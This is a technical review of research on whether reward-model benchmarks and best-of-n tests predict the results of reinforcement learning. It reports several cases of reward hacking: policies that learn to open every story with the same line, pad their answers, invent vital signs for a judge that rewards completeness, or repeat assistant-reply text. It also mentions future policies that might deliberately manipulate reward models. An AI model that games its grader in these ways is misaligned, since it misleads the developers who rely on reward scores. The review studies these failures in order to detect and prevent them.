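Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. *Reward variance* is the variance of these scores over the outputs a policy produces for one prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if reward variance is low for the starting policy, both the proxy reward and the gold reward rise slowly under policy gradient.

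The earlier formula for how logits change shows why. If outputs share no features, it implies that the average proxy reward rises at the rate

Σ π(y)² · (proxy reward of y − average proxy reward)².

This can't exceed the reward variance, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). By a similar argument, the gold reward can't rise faster than the product of the standard deviations of the proxy and gold scores.

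Suppose two outputs are equally likely, with gold rewards of 0 and 1. One reward model scores them 0 and 1, and another scores them 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the outputs correctly, so both are 100% accurate, but training with the second initially raises the gold reward only 1/100 as fast. Over a limited number of steps, a less accurate reward model with widely spread scores can therefore raise the gold reward more than an accurate one with closely spaced scores.

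The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate a weak policy's outputs but give a stronger policy's outputs almost identical scores. Razin and colleagues conclude that different starting policies need different reward models, so a benchmark that ignores the policy cannot rank reward models correctly for every policy.

Reward variance predicts the speed of training but not its result. If a worthless output has the highest score, the policy reaches it sooner when the variance is higher. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) normalises scores, which removes simple differences of scale.

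### Leaving out the harmless mistakes

Shang and colleagues used their theory of benign errors to design a better accuracy measure. Training seldom makes an output more common if its proxy reward is below the policy's average, so they stopped counting mistakes among such outputs. Their *harm-aware accuracy* is

share of items where max( r(y⁺), V ) > the highest r(y⁻),

where V is the average proxy reward of the starting policy's own outputs to that prompt. If V is 0.6, the preferred output scores 0.3 and the worse one 0.4, ordinary accuracy counts a mistake and harm-aware accuracy does not. If the worse output scores 0.7, both count a mistake. Estimating V requires samples from the policy, so the result describes a reward model and a policy together.

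They tested the measure with 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, each with one to three billion parameters. They trained every language model on every reward model three times, using a policy gradient algorithm and general-purpose prompts from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, a reward model outside the 13, supplied the gold reward. For each language model, they calculated the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in gold reward. They also recorded how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

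Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain than ordinary accuracy did, and it usually led to a better choice of reward model. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, so even harm-aware accuracy might have no predictive value for any single language model.

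The correlations were weak even under favourable conditions. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts used in training, and they used ArmoRM both to label the test pairs and to judge the trained policies, so neither a change of prompts nor a difference in how quality was judged can explain the result. Results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used a different gold reward model, trained on other prompts or used a GPT model to judge the policies.

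They also tried giving more weight to items whose outputs the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help. So items with improbable outputs were probably not the main reason that ordinary accuracy predicted badly.

One weakness of harm-aware accuracy is that it also does not penalise a reward model for underrating the best outputs, an error that is not harmless under the theory. If the policy already writes better answers than the benchmark contains, almost every item may fall below V, and a reward model could then score close to 100% however it ranks them.

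### Better judges, worse rewarders

Many developers now use *generative reward models*, language models that read two outputs and write a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) compares two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the preference part of PPE. Each provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up, and the proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

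Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on creative writing. Their gold judge was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story with more votes from each pair. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used it to label pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) to reproduce its labels. "Answer-only" judges gave just the verdict and were trained by supervised fine-tuning. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by RL, with a reward for a correct verdict.

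The thinking judges were more accurate on fixed story pairs at every size. At four billion parameters, RL raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy with online *direct preference optimisation*. At every step, the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge therefore has to compare stories from a policy that keeps changing. To measure real progress, they had the gold judge compare stories from many points in training and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

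The answer-only judge trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight settings with matched policy and judge sizes. The thinking judge led in the other setting, which had the smallest policy, by 35 points. On average, the answer-only judge's policy peaked 126 points higher, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The largest gap, 302 points, came with the largest policy. Five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero, but the intervals reflect only uncertainty in the comparisons, not variation between repeated training runs.

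The thinking judges' policies also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one run where the policy and the thinking judge had four billion parameters each, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The policy was overoptimised against a judge that had scored well on fixed data. By step 460 it was rated below a policy trained with the same model as judge before that model had any judge training, although it had peaked far higher.

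Training the judge for longer could also make the resulting policy worse. Raychev and colleagues saved one thinking judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy.

The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as response format, and either difference could explain these results. The experiment has no thinking judges trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same scale and no answer-only judges trained by RL, so it does not show that reasoning makes a judge a worse source of reward.

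The ranking also depends on the gold judge, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning. On stories unlike the human ones it was trained on, it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that have nothing to do with quality. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy opened with the same line, but the gold judge still rated them highly.

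Raychev and colleagues asked a larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies in each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear preference. The answer-only win rates were 43% and 63% in the two settings, whereas the gold ratings imply about 68% and 82%. Part of the answer-only advantage therefore seems specific to the gold judge. This leaves a narrower finding, that accuracy at reproducing the gold judge's verdicts on human stories did not predict which judge would train the policy that the same gold judge rated highest.

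### A judge that gives everything full marks

Xie, Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal without changing the type of judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, and the reward adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets. Most of their judges were *probes*, linear classifiers that read the internal activations of a frozen language model and estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. GPT-4o supplied the labels and evaluated the final policies.

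The table shows each judge's score on a fixed set of science answers, alongside the score of the policy trained with that judge from Qwen3-4B-Base. The fixed-data score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The starting policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Score on fixed data | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
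| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the weakest policy. To see why, Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from each of three runs at step 800. The 8B probe gave every answer in its groups more than 0.95 out of 1, and its scores within a group had an average standard deviation of 0.0005. The 1.7B probe's scores varied about 60 times as much. The 8B probe shows *score saturation*, in which a judge can hardly distinguish the policy's outputs, however well it separates the good and bad answers in a benchmark.

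Xie and colleagues suggest that saturated scores gave the training algorithm too little signal. But with the usual normalisation, almost equal scores can still produce full-sized updates. Differences of less than a thousandth, which may be meaningless, would then determine what the model learns.

Saturation may also be a result of the training. By step 800, the policy had long been trained to score highly on the 8B probe, and its answers averaged 1.000 on the probe but only 0.506 from GPT-4o. One answer that GPT-4o scored zero consisted partly of repeated text that normally introduces an assistant's reply. Scores from the first steps of training would show whether the probe was saturated from the outset. If it was, a developer could detect the problem by scoring a few dozen outputs before training.

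The evidence is limited in other ways. Eight groups make only 32 answers per judge, and the confidence intervals for the best and worst probes' policies just overlap. Xie and colleagues also refitted the probes for RL on about a fifth as many labelled answers, so the judges scored on fixed data were closely related, but not identical, to the ones used in RL.

### Is accuracy at least necessary?

Malik and colleagues reply to such results that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RL. Their experiments with three spoiled reward models support this. Training with the worst, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. A model that scored 21.9, slightly below guessing, left the policy's score unchanged, and one that scored 42.0 produced a modest gain.

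The evidence that benchmark scores predict training results is stronger in robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and RL success on simulated robot tasks. The reward models estimated the simulator's own reward from videos of whole episodes, and the researchers measured accuracy by average error on episodes held out from training. A simulated arm with a few tasks can do far fewer things than a language model can write, so held-out episodes may well cover most of what a trained policy does.

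The requirement is low, though. Among Malik and colleagues' matched reward models, one scoring 49.8 worked as well in training as one scoring 68.7. Raychev and colleagues' untrained thinking judge still improved its policy considerably with about 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is not strictly necessary, because a reward model could fail to separate mediocre outputs from bad ones and still train an excellent policy if it always ranked the best outputs highest. Such a reward model is unlikely in practice, so it is sensible to reject those with very low scores, but nothing in these studies supports preferring a score of 75% to one of 70%.

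### Existence, identity, timing and ranking

A high benchmark score does not rule out a flaw in a reward model, although a failed item proves that one exists. RewardBench 2 contains roughly 7,500 outputs. If one in 1,000 of them triggered a flaw, the reward model would fail seven or eight items and lose about 0.4 points, less than the two-point gap between the top two reward models on the leaderboard. The benchmark may also contain no outputs that trigger the flaw, since its outputs mostly come from models other than the one a developer will train.

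Benchmark scores are little help in predicting which failure training will find. For example, no accuracy score could have predicted a policy that opens almost every story with the same line. Scores for separate domains do indicate to some extent where to expect damage from best-of-n, but they are less useful for PPO. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted the PPO results on mathematics better, with a correlation of 0.31.

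A score that depends only on the reward model cannot predict when a policy's gold rating will peak. Raychev and colleagues trained four policies of different sizes with the same thinking judge, so the judge's accuracy was identical in all four cases. The largest policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and the second largest around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the records ended after about 460 steps.

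Fixed benchmarks are best at ranking reward models, and they are useful for best-of-n. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports significantly higher correlations with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks, so a closer match to the intended use may help. But a high correlation across many reward models can come mainly from the bad ones, and a developer usually has to choose between good ones. Among Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, picking the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score would have lost 94% of the improvement that PPO achieved with the best one. Among the nine matched reward models, picking the highest scorer would have lost 14%, and picking at random would have lost 10% on average.

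## Do distribution-shift benchmarks cover the shift that training causes?

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the examples a model learned from and the examples it meets later. Some benchmarks measure how much accuracy a model loses under such a shift by comparing its results on a chosen training distribution and a different test distribution. Optimising a policy against a reward model also causes a shift, because the reward model has to score outputs unlike its training examples. A distribution-shift benchmark might therefore reveal failures that an ordinary benchmark misses, if its shift is similar to the one that optimisation causes.

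### Hospitals, cameras and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of distribution-shift benchmarks. It divides each of its ten datasets into domains, such as hospitals or countries, and tests models on either new domains or a different mix of the training domains. A tumour classifier had 93.2% accuracy on new images from the hospitals in its training data, but 70.3% on images from another hospital. A classifier of toxic comments had 92.2% accuracy on average, but 56.0% on the subpopulation where it did worst.

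Natural shifts do not always cause such drops. Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop, and they left out a driving dataset because changes in weather, time and place barely affected the results. They also checked whether the shifted examples were simply harder. For satellite images, a model trained on both distributions scored 48.6% in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for a model trained only on the original one, so the shift itself caused most of the drop.

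If the same domains appear later in different proportions, average accuracy cannot fall below accuracy in the worst domain, as long as the examples within each domain stay the same. An optimiser changes those examples. If the one-in-1,000 flaw occurs equally often on every topic, accuracy is high even on the worst topic, yet best-of-1,000 still selects a worthless output most of the time.

Koh and colleagues explicitly exclude shift that training causes. They consider only data distributions that are "independent of the model" and leave feedback loops to other work.

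*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, comes a little closer. It has static shifts, which the tester sets before the robot starts, and runtime interventions, whose timing and form depend on what has happened in the episode so far. The test conditions thus depend partly on the policy. However, the benchmark still sets the rules for intervening and keeps the success criterion fixed. The interventions test whether a robot can still do the task when something changes, not whether it can find a flaw in the success criterion.

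### Unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar responses

During RL, the developer supplies the prompts and the optimiser changes only the responses, so it is useful to know which of the two affects a reward model more. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured ranking accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices were right.

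| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts, which is a concern for RL because training changes the responses. LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced random words at increasing rates. With light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. If this carries over to RL, a reward model's confidence is a poor warning sign of errors when the policy has changed only slightly. However, scrambled summaries are a poor stand-in for text that a policy has learned to write, and LeVine and colleagues do not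 claim that they represent any real shift.

They also tried to detect unfamiliar examples with an *energy score*, −ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. A higher score is supposed to mean a less familiar example. When only the responses were in another language, a shifted example scored higher than an ordinary one 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

This detector would probably fail under optimisation. The energy score is within ln 2 (about 0.7) of the negative of the higher reward, so a high reward counts as a sign of familiarity. An exploit with a very high reward would look more familiar than an honest summary.

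Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of reward model under distribution shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. An explicit reward model is the usual separate network. An implicit one comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose trained policy π implies a reward of β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) for each output y, where π₀ is the starting policy. Lin and colleagues trained both on one preference dataset and tested them on that dataset and five others.

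The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on data like the training set, about what chance would give. It won 95% on the other datasets, though the differences were modest. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average across five shift settings, and 7% lower at most.

The reward models ranked in the same order when Lin and colleagues used them to train a policy. They ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label the policy's new outputs. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. This is evidence that a shift benchmark can correctly rank reward models that score equally on an ordinary test, but it is one comparison between two reward models.

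One of their test sets contains responses from a Llama model already trained with several rounds of DPO. This is probably the closest shift in these benchmarks to the one that training causes. But the Llama model was not trained against the reward models under test, so its responses had no particular tendency to exploit those models' errors.

### Longer, prettier and wrong

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models for one suspected weakness, a preference for style over substance. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct response and an incorrect one. In most domains GPT-4o wrote both, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each response comes in three styles (short, long, and long with Markdown formatting), which gives nine pairings of correct and incorrect responses per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the three pairings in which the incorrect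 response has the more elaborate style, and "easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct response does.

The reward model with the best overall score had 89.0% easy accuracy, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% hard accuracy, which is worse than guessing. On hard mathematics pairs, its accuracy was 28.4%. In one example, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

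One model in the top 20, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, had the opposite bias. Its hard accuracy was 69.4% and its easy accuracy was 57.5%. With most of these reward models, a policy might learn to pad its answers, but with SOLAR it might learn to make them too short.

Liu and colleagues checked their benchmark against four reward models and the policies that other researchers had trained with PPO using those models. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat prompts produced policies that relied less on length and formatting to do well. This is direct evidence that a bias measured in a reward model can pass to the policy.

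The evidence that the benchmark predicts general quality is weaker. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-value is consistent with 12 data points, which would be four reward models in three domains, so the points would not be independent. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but same-style accuracy for code. They give a reason, but using different measures for different domains makes a high correlation easier to find.

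On RM-Bench, implicit reward models beat explicit ones on each of four training datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Lin and colleagues found that explicit models did better on the distribution shifts they tested. The two teams used different models as well as different tests, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear, but a developer relying on one benchmark would choose the opposite kind of model from a developer relying on the other.

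### Changes that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the wording or format of RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors, or apply to one domain, such as renaming the variables in a program.

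Accuracy fell for all kinds of reward model, large and small, in many cases to below 50%. One drop exposed a fault in RewardBench's mathematics items, where the correct response always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven explicit reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

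Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases of a response similar scores. Compared with a standard model from the same starting point, it was less accurate on the original items in all four categories, but more accurate on the changed items in three of them. On chat, the standard model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3%, and the new model's from 90.5% to 82.6%. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, a language model judge preferred the new model's choices, in up to 59% of cases. Here, accuracy on the changed items was a better guide to which reward model was more useful than accuracy on the originals. However, the same Llama model wrote the training paraphrases and judged the results, which may have helped the new reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare other methods of robust training.

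Wu and colleagues' main measure can miss reward-model errors that matter for RL. Many of their changes apply to both responses in a pair, and an error counts only if the ranking flips. Suppose a reward model adds one point to any response in quotation marks. If both responses have them, the ranking stays the same and the measure records no error. During training, a response with quotation marks is compared with responses without them, so the policy learns to add them every time. Wu and colleagues also found changes that hardly affected accuracy but greatly altered the scores, and they warn that this could make RL unstable. RM-Bench avoids the problem for style because it pairs responses in different styles.

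### A shift that follows the grader's errors

All these test sets are the same for every reward model, but optimisation produces a different set of outputs for each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the *reward-model generalisation gap* as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's distribution. The optimised policy's distribution depends on the reward model's mistakes. KL-penalised training shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift as an exponential tilt of the starting policy.

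Natural shift does not tend towards inputs where the model fails. A camera in a new forest may photograph animals that a classifier mislabels, but nobody chose the forest for that reason.

Two graders with the same accuracy on a shifted test can therefore lead to very different policies. Suppose the test has ten outputs, ranked from worst to best, which make 45 pairs. Grader L puts the five best outputs first, in the correct order, but reverses the order of the five worst, which makes ten errors. Grader T puts the worst output at the top, which makes nine errors, and swaps two neighbouring mediocre outputs, which makes a tenth. Both graders rank 35 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 78%.

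Suppose a policy produces the ten outputs equally often, and a developer draws ten samples and keeps the one the grader scores highest. With grader T, the developer keeps the worst output 65% of the time. With grader L, the developer keeps one of the five worst outputs only if all ten samples come from that group, which happens 0.1% of the time.

Counting only errors on top-scored outputs may not be enough to fix this, because which outputs are top-scored depends on the grader, and the ones that matter most may not be in the test set. An output that grader T wrongly scores highly may be scored correctly by every other grader.

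### Judges trained on the policy's own answers

If unfamiliar outputs are the problem, a developer can train the reward model on outputs from the policy it will score. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared this *on-policy* training with training on other models' outputs. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B. The reward model was a judge, Qwen3-32B, which decides whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct without seeing a reference answer.

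Aggarwal and colleagues trained three versions of the judge by RL, each on solutions from a different model, with a larger model supplying the labels. Each version became more accurate on held-out solutions from the same model as its training data. The researchers then trained the policy separately with each version and with the original judge, and averaged each trained policy's scores over five mathematics competitions. The starting policy scored 35.20.

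| Source of the judge's training solutions | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|
| None (original judge) | 41.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.41 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself | 43.41 |

Training the judge on another model's solutions raised its validation accuracy, but the resulting policies were slightly worse than with no judge training. A developer who looked only at validation accuracy would have expected an improvement in all three cases.

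The differences are small, and one competition accounts for much of the on-policy judge's lead. Without the 2024 Harvard-MIT tournament, the on-policy judge leads the original judge by only 0.3 points and the other two trained judges by 1.3. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on validation data from another model than for the benefit of on-policy training.

"On-policy" here means only that the solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B before its own RL began. The judge was trained on the starting policy's solutions, but not on whatever the policy learned to write later. Collecting new solutions and labels during the run would keep the judge's training data closer to the policy's current output, but this would detect failures as they appeared instead of predicting them.

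### When an algorithm designs its own test

Protein engineers face the same problem. They measure the fitness of some proteins, train a model to predict it, and then search for new proteins with high predicted fitness. The search favours proteins whose fitness the model overestimates. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of shift *feedback covariate shift*. The labelled data determine the model, and the model determines which inputs it must predict next, but the true relationship between an input and its label stays the same.

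The method gives a range of plausible values for each new input without relying on the model's own confidence. For each candidate value, it calculates how large the model's error would be if that value were true, and compares this with the errors on the labelled examples. An importance weight makes a labelled example count for more if the design algorithm would be likely to propose it. The range includes every candidate value whose error is not unusually large.

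Fannjiang and colleagues prove that their 90% prediction ranges contain the true value at least 90% of the time, for any prediction model and even when the model is used to choose the inputs. The proof requires the importance weights to be known and the original distribution to give some probability to every input the algorithm might propose. The guarantee holds on average over repetitions of the whole process, not for each proposal separately.

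In the one-in-1,000 example, the guarantee needs a lot of labelled data to be useful. Suppose a fixed, optimised policy produces only the worthless output. Good outputs then have an importance weight of zero, so only labelled examples of the worthless output count. With fewer than nine of them, the 90% range includes every possible value. Finding nine by random sampling takes about 9,000 labelled outputs on average. Unlike a 99.9% accuracy figure, an unlimited range at least makes it clear that the data cannot support a prediction.

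The full method is much harder to apply to language models. The weight of each labelled example depends on what the design algorithm would have proposed if it had been trained with the new example in place of that one. Calculating this directly would mean retraining the reward model and the policy for every labelled example. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend their method for choosing how aggressively to optimise. In RL, this would mean choosing β, but a developer would first have to run the optimisation at each setting.

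### Biases that someone has thought of

Shift benchmarks can predict failures that their designers already suspect. If a reward model scores long wrong answers above short correct ones, a developer has good reason to expect a policy trained on it to write long answers. RM-Bench's results on four policies support this, as does the finding that Wu and colleagues' robust training improved best-of-64 results.

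A change that lowers accuracy can only do damage in training if the policy is able to make it and it raises the policy's reward, so the size of the accuracy drop does not show how much damage training will do. Several of Wu and colleagues' changes affect only the prompt, for example by encoding it with shifted letters, and a policy cannot rewrite its prompts. It can make typing errors, but training does not reward them if they lower the score. A more useful test for RL would be to take an ordinary response, make one change that does not improve it, and see whether the score goes up.

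Even for that test, someone has to think of the change first. Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand, without targeting a particular reward model, and they expect changes learned against a specific model to do more harm. Training a policy searches for such changes. In the clinical notes experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the policy learned to invent vital signs because the judge rewarded completeness. Paraphrasing the notes, adding typos or changing their format would not have exposed this flaw, because none of those changes adds a false blood pressure reading.

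## Does best-of-n selection show in advance what reinforcement learning will do?

Best-of-n selection can expose a reward model's errors without anyone having to guess what they are. A tester applies it to the starting policy with increasing values of n and measures the average gold reward of the selected outputs. If that average rises and then falls, overoptimisation begins at the peak. The test requires no training, so a developer can run it before deciding whether to use the reward model for RL.

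### One pool of samples for every n

A tester can estimate the whole curve from one pool of samples. Suppose the pool has N outputs to a prompt, ranked from the highest proxy reward to the lowest, and imagine drawing n of them at random. Best-of-n selects the output at rank j if the draw includes it and none of the j − 1 outputs above it. The probability of this is

C(N − j, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each output's gold reward by its probability and adding the results gives the average over every possible draw. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, uses this formula to evaluate image generators.

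For example, suppose five outputs, ordered from highest to lowest proxy reward, have gold rewards of 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average gold reward of the output that best-of-n selects is 0.4 for n = 1, 0.5 for n = 2, 0.4 for n = 3, 0.2 for n = 4 and 0 for n = 5. It falls after n = 2 because the reward model ranks a bad output first.

The estimate becomes noisier as n approaches N, because the top-ranked output has a weight of n/N. In a pool of N = 1,000 outputs, it counts for 10% of the estimate at n = 100 and for all of it at n = 1,000. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise.

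### How far selection can move a policy

Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below output y. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n selects y only when the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Selection therefore multiplies y's starting probability by

n · uⁿ⁻¹.

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the same factor for weighting outputs when a developer trains a model for use with best-of-n. When n is large, outputs in the middle of the ranking get almost no weight.

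The factor is highest for the top-scoring output, where it equals n, the limit stated earlier. The limit also holds when outputs tie, because best-of-n can only select an output that appears among the n draws, and an output appears there with probability at most n times its starting probability. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a related measure to compare a target policy with the starting one. For each output, it takes any probability the target gives above n times the starting probability, then adds up these excesses. Best-of-n cannot reproduce any of that excess, however good the reward model is.

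The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same factor over the selected outputs. For the highest of n random draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an upper bound, because ties make the true value smaller. The bound is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

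RL can move a policy this far with far fewer samples. The KL divergence of a long output is the sum of the changes at each token, so an average change of 0.04 nats per token over 500 tokens gives 20 nats. Training also builds up a change in stages. Suppose three independent habits each raise the proxy reward, and each appears in one output in 1,000. All three appear together in one output in a billion. Best-of-1,000 finds an output with at least one habit 95% of the time, but one with two or more only 0.3% of the time. RL can make the first habit common and then reinforce the second in outputs that already have the first, so reaching all three takes thousands of samples rather than a billion.

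This shortcut exists only if each habit earns some reward by itself. If the reward required all three at once, an RL run of about 5.3 million outputs, the size of R1-Zero's, would have a 0.5% chance of sampling the combination at least once before training changed the policy.

### The two curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with RL under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

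They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

RL: gold reward = d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the RL curve at d = e^(α/β − 1).

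The peak of a best-of-n curve can be hard to see. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, where n is about 150. At n = 1,000 it is still within 5% of the peak, and it returns to its starting value only when n reaches about 24 million. A tester who stops at 1,000 samples could easily mistake the curve for a harmless plateau.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it extrapolated well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. They used weaker selection to forecast the results of stronger selection, but did not use selection to forecast the results of RL. They fitted separate coefficients for RL. As reward models grew, both best-of-n coefficients changed, whereas α for RL stayed nearly constant. Their results give no way to convert one pair of coefficients into the other.

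The ranking of reward models carried over to RL better. Larger reward models had a lower β under both methods, so a developer using best-of-n to choose one for RL would have correctly picked a larger one. But these reward models came from one family and differed mainly in size, so the two methods were more likely to rank them the same way than they would be with the varied reward models a developer might be choosing between.

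### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

In these experiments, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. One reason is that KL increases even with changes that have no effect on reward. If a policy learns to open every answer with a greeting that used to open one answer in 1,000, the change adds 6.9 nats of KL, which is more than the total for best-of-1,000. Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. So if best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, a developer cannot assume that RL will too.

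The proxy reward is a better scale for comparing best-of-n with RL, because the two methods' gold rewards looked much more alike when plotted against it. RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but later reached a higher gold peak. A developer could note the proxy reward at which best-of-n's gold reward peaks and check an RL run closely once it passes that value. In these experiments, stopping RL there would probably have ended it somewhat before its gold reward peaked. The proxy reward that RL will reach is harder to predict, and Gao and colleagues found no formula that extrapolated it satisfactorily.

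They also expected their curves to fail for more capable policies that deliberately manipulate the reward model, because none of their models could do this.

### An all-clear that did not hold

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found reward models that passed a large best-of-n test but still failed in RL. They used a similar design with open models, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They trained five copies of each reward model from different random seeds and combined their scores. One cautious rule took the lowest score, and another took the average and subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the copies.

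Best-of-n showed no overoptimisation with either cautious rule up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. PPO without a KL penalty still overoptimised against the same ensembles. Its policies moved much further from the initial policy, in some runs past 150 nats, although the researchers calculated KL differently for PPO. A small KL penalty prevented the overoptimisation without a notable loss of performance.

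Best-of-n did show which rules would work better under PPO. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores led to overoptimisation under best-of-n, but the cautious rules did not. The cautious rules also gave better final policies under PPO without a penalty. But the ranking can reverse. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the reward models that chose best among 16 answers produced some of the weakest policies when used for training.

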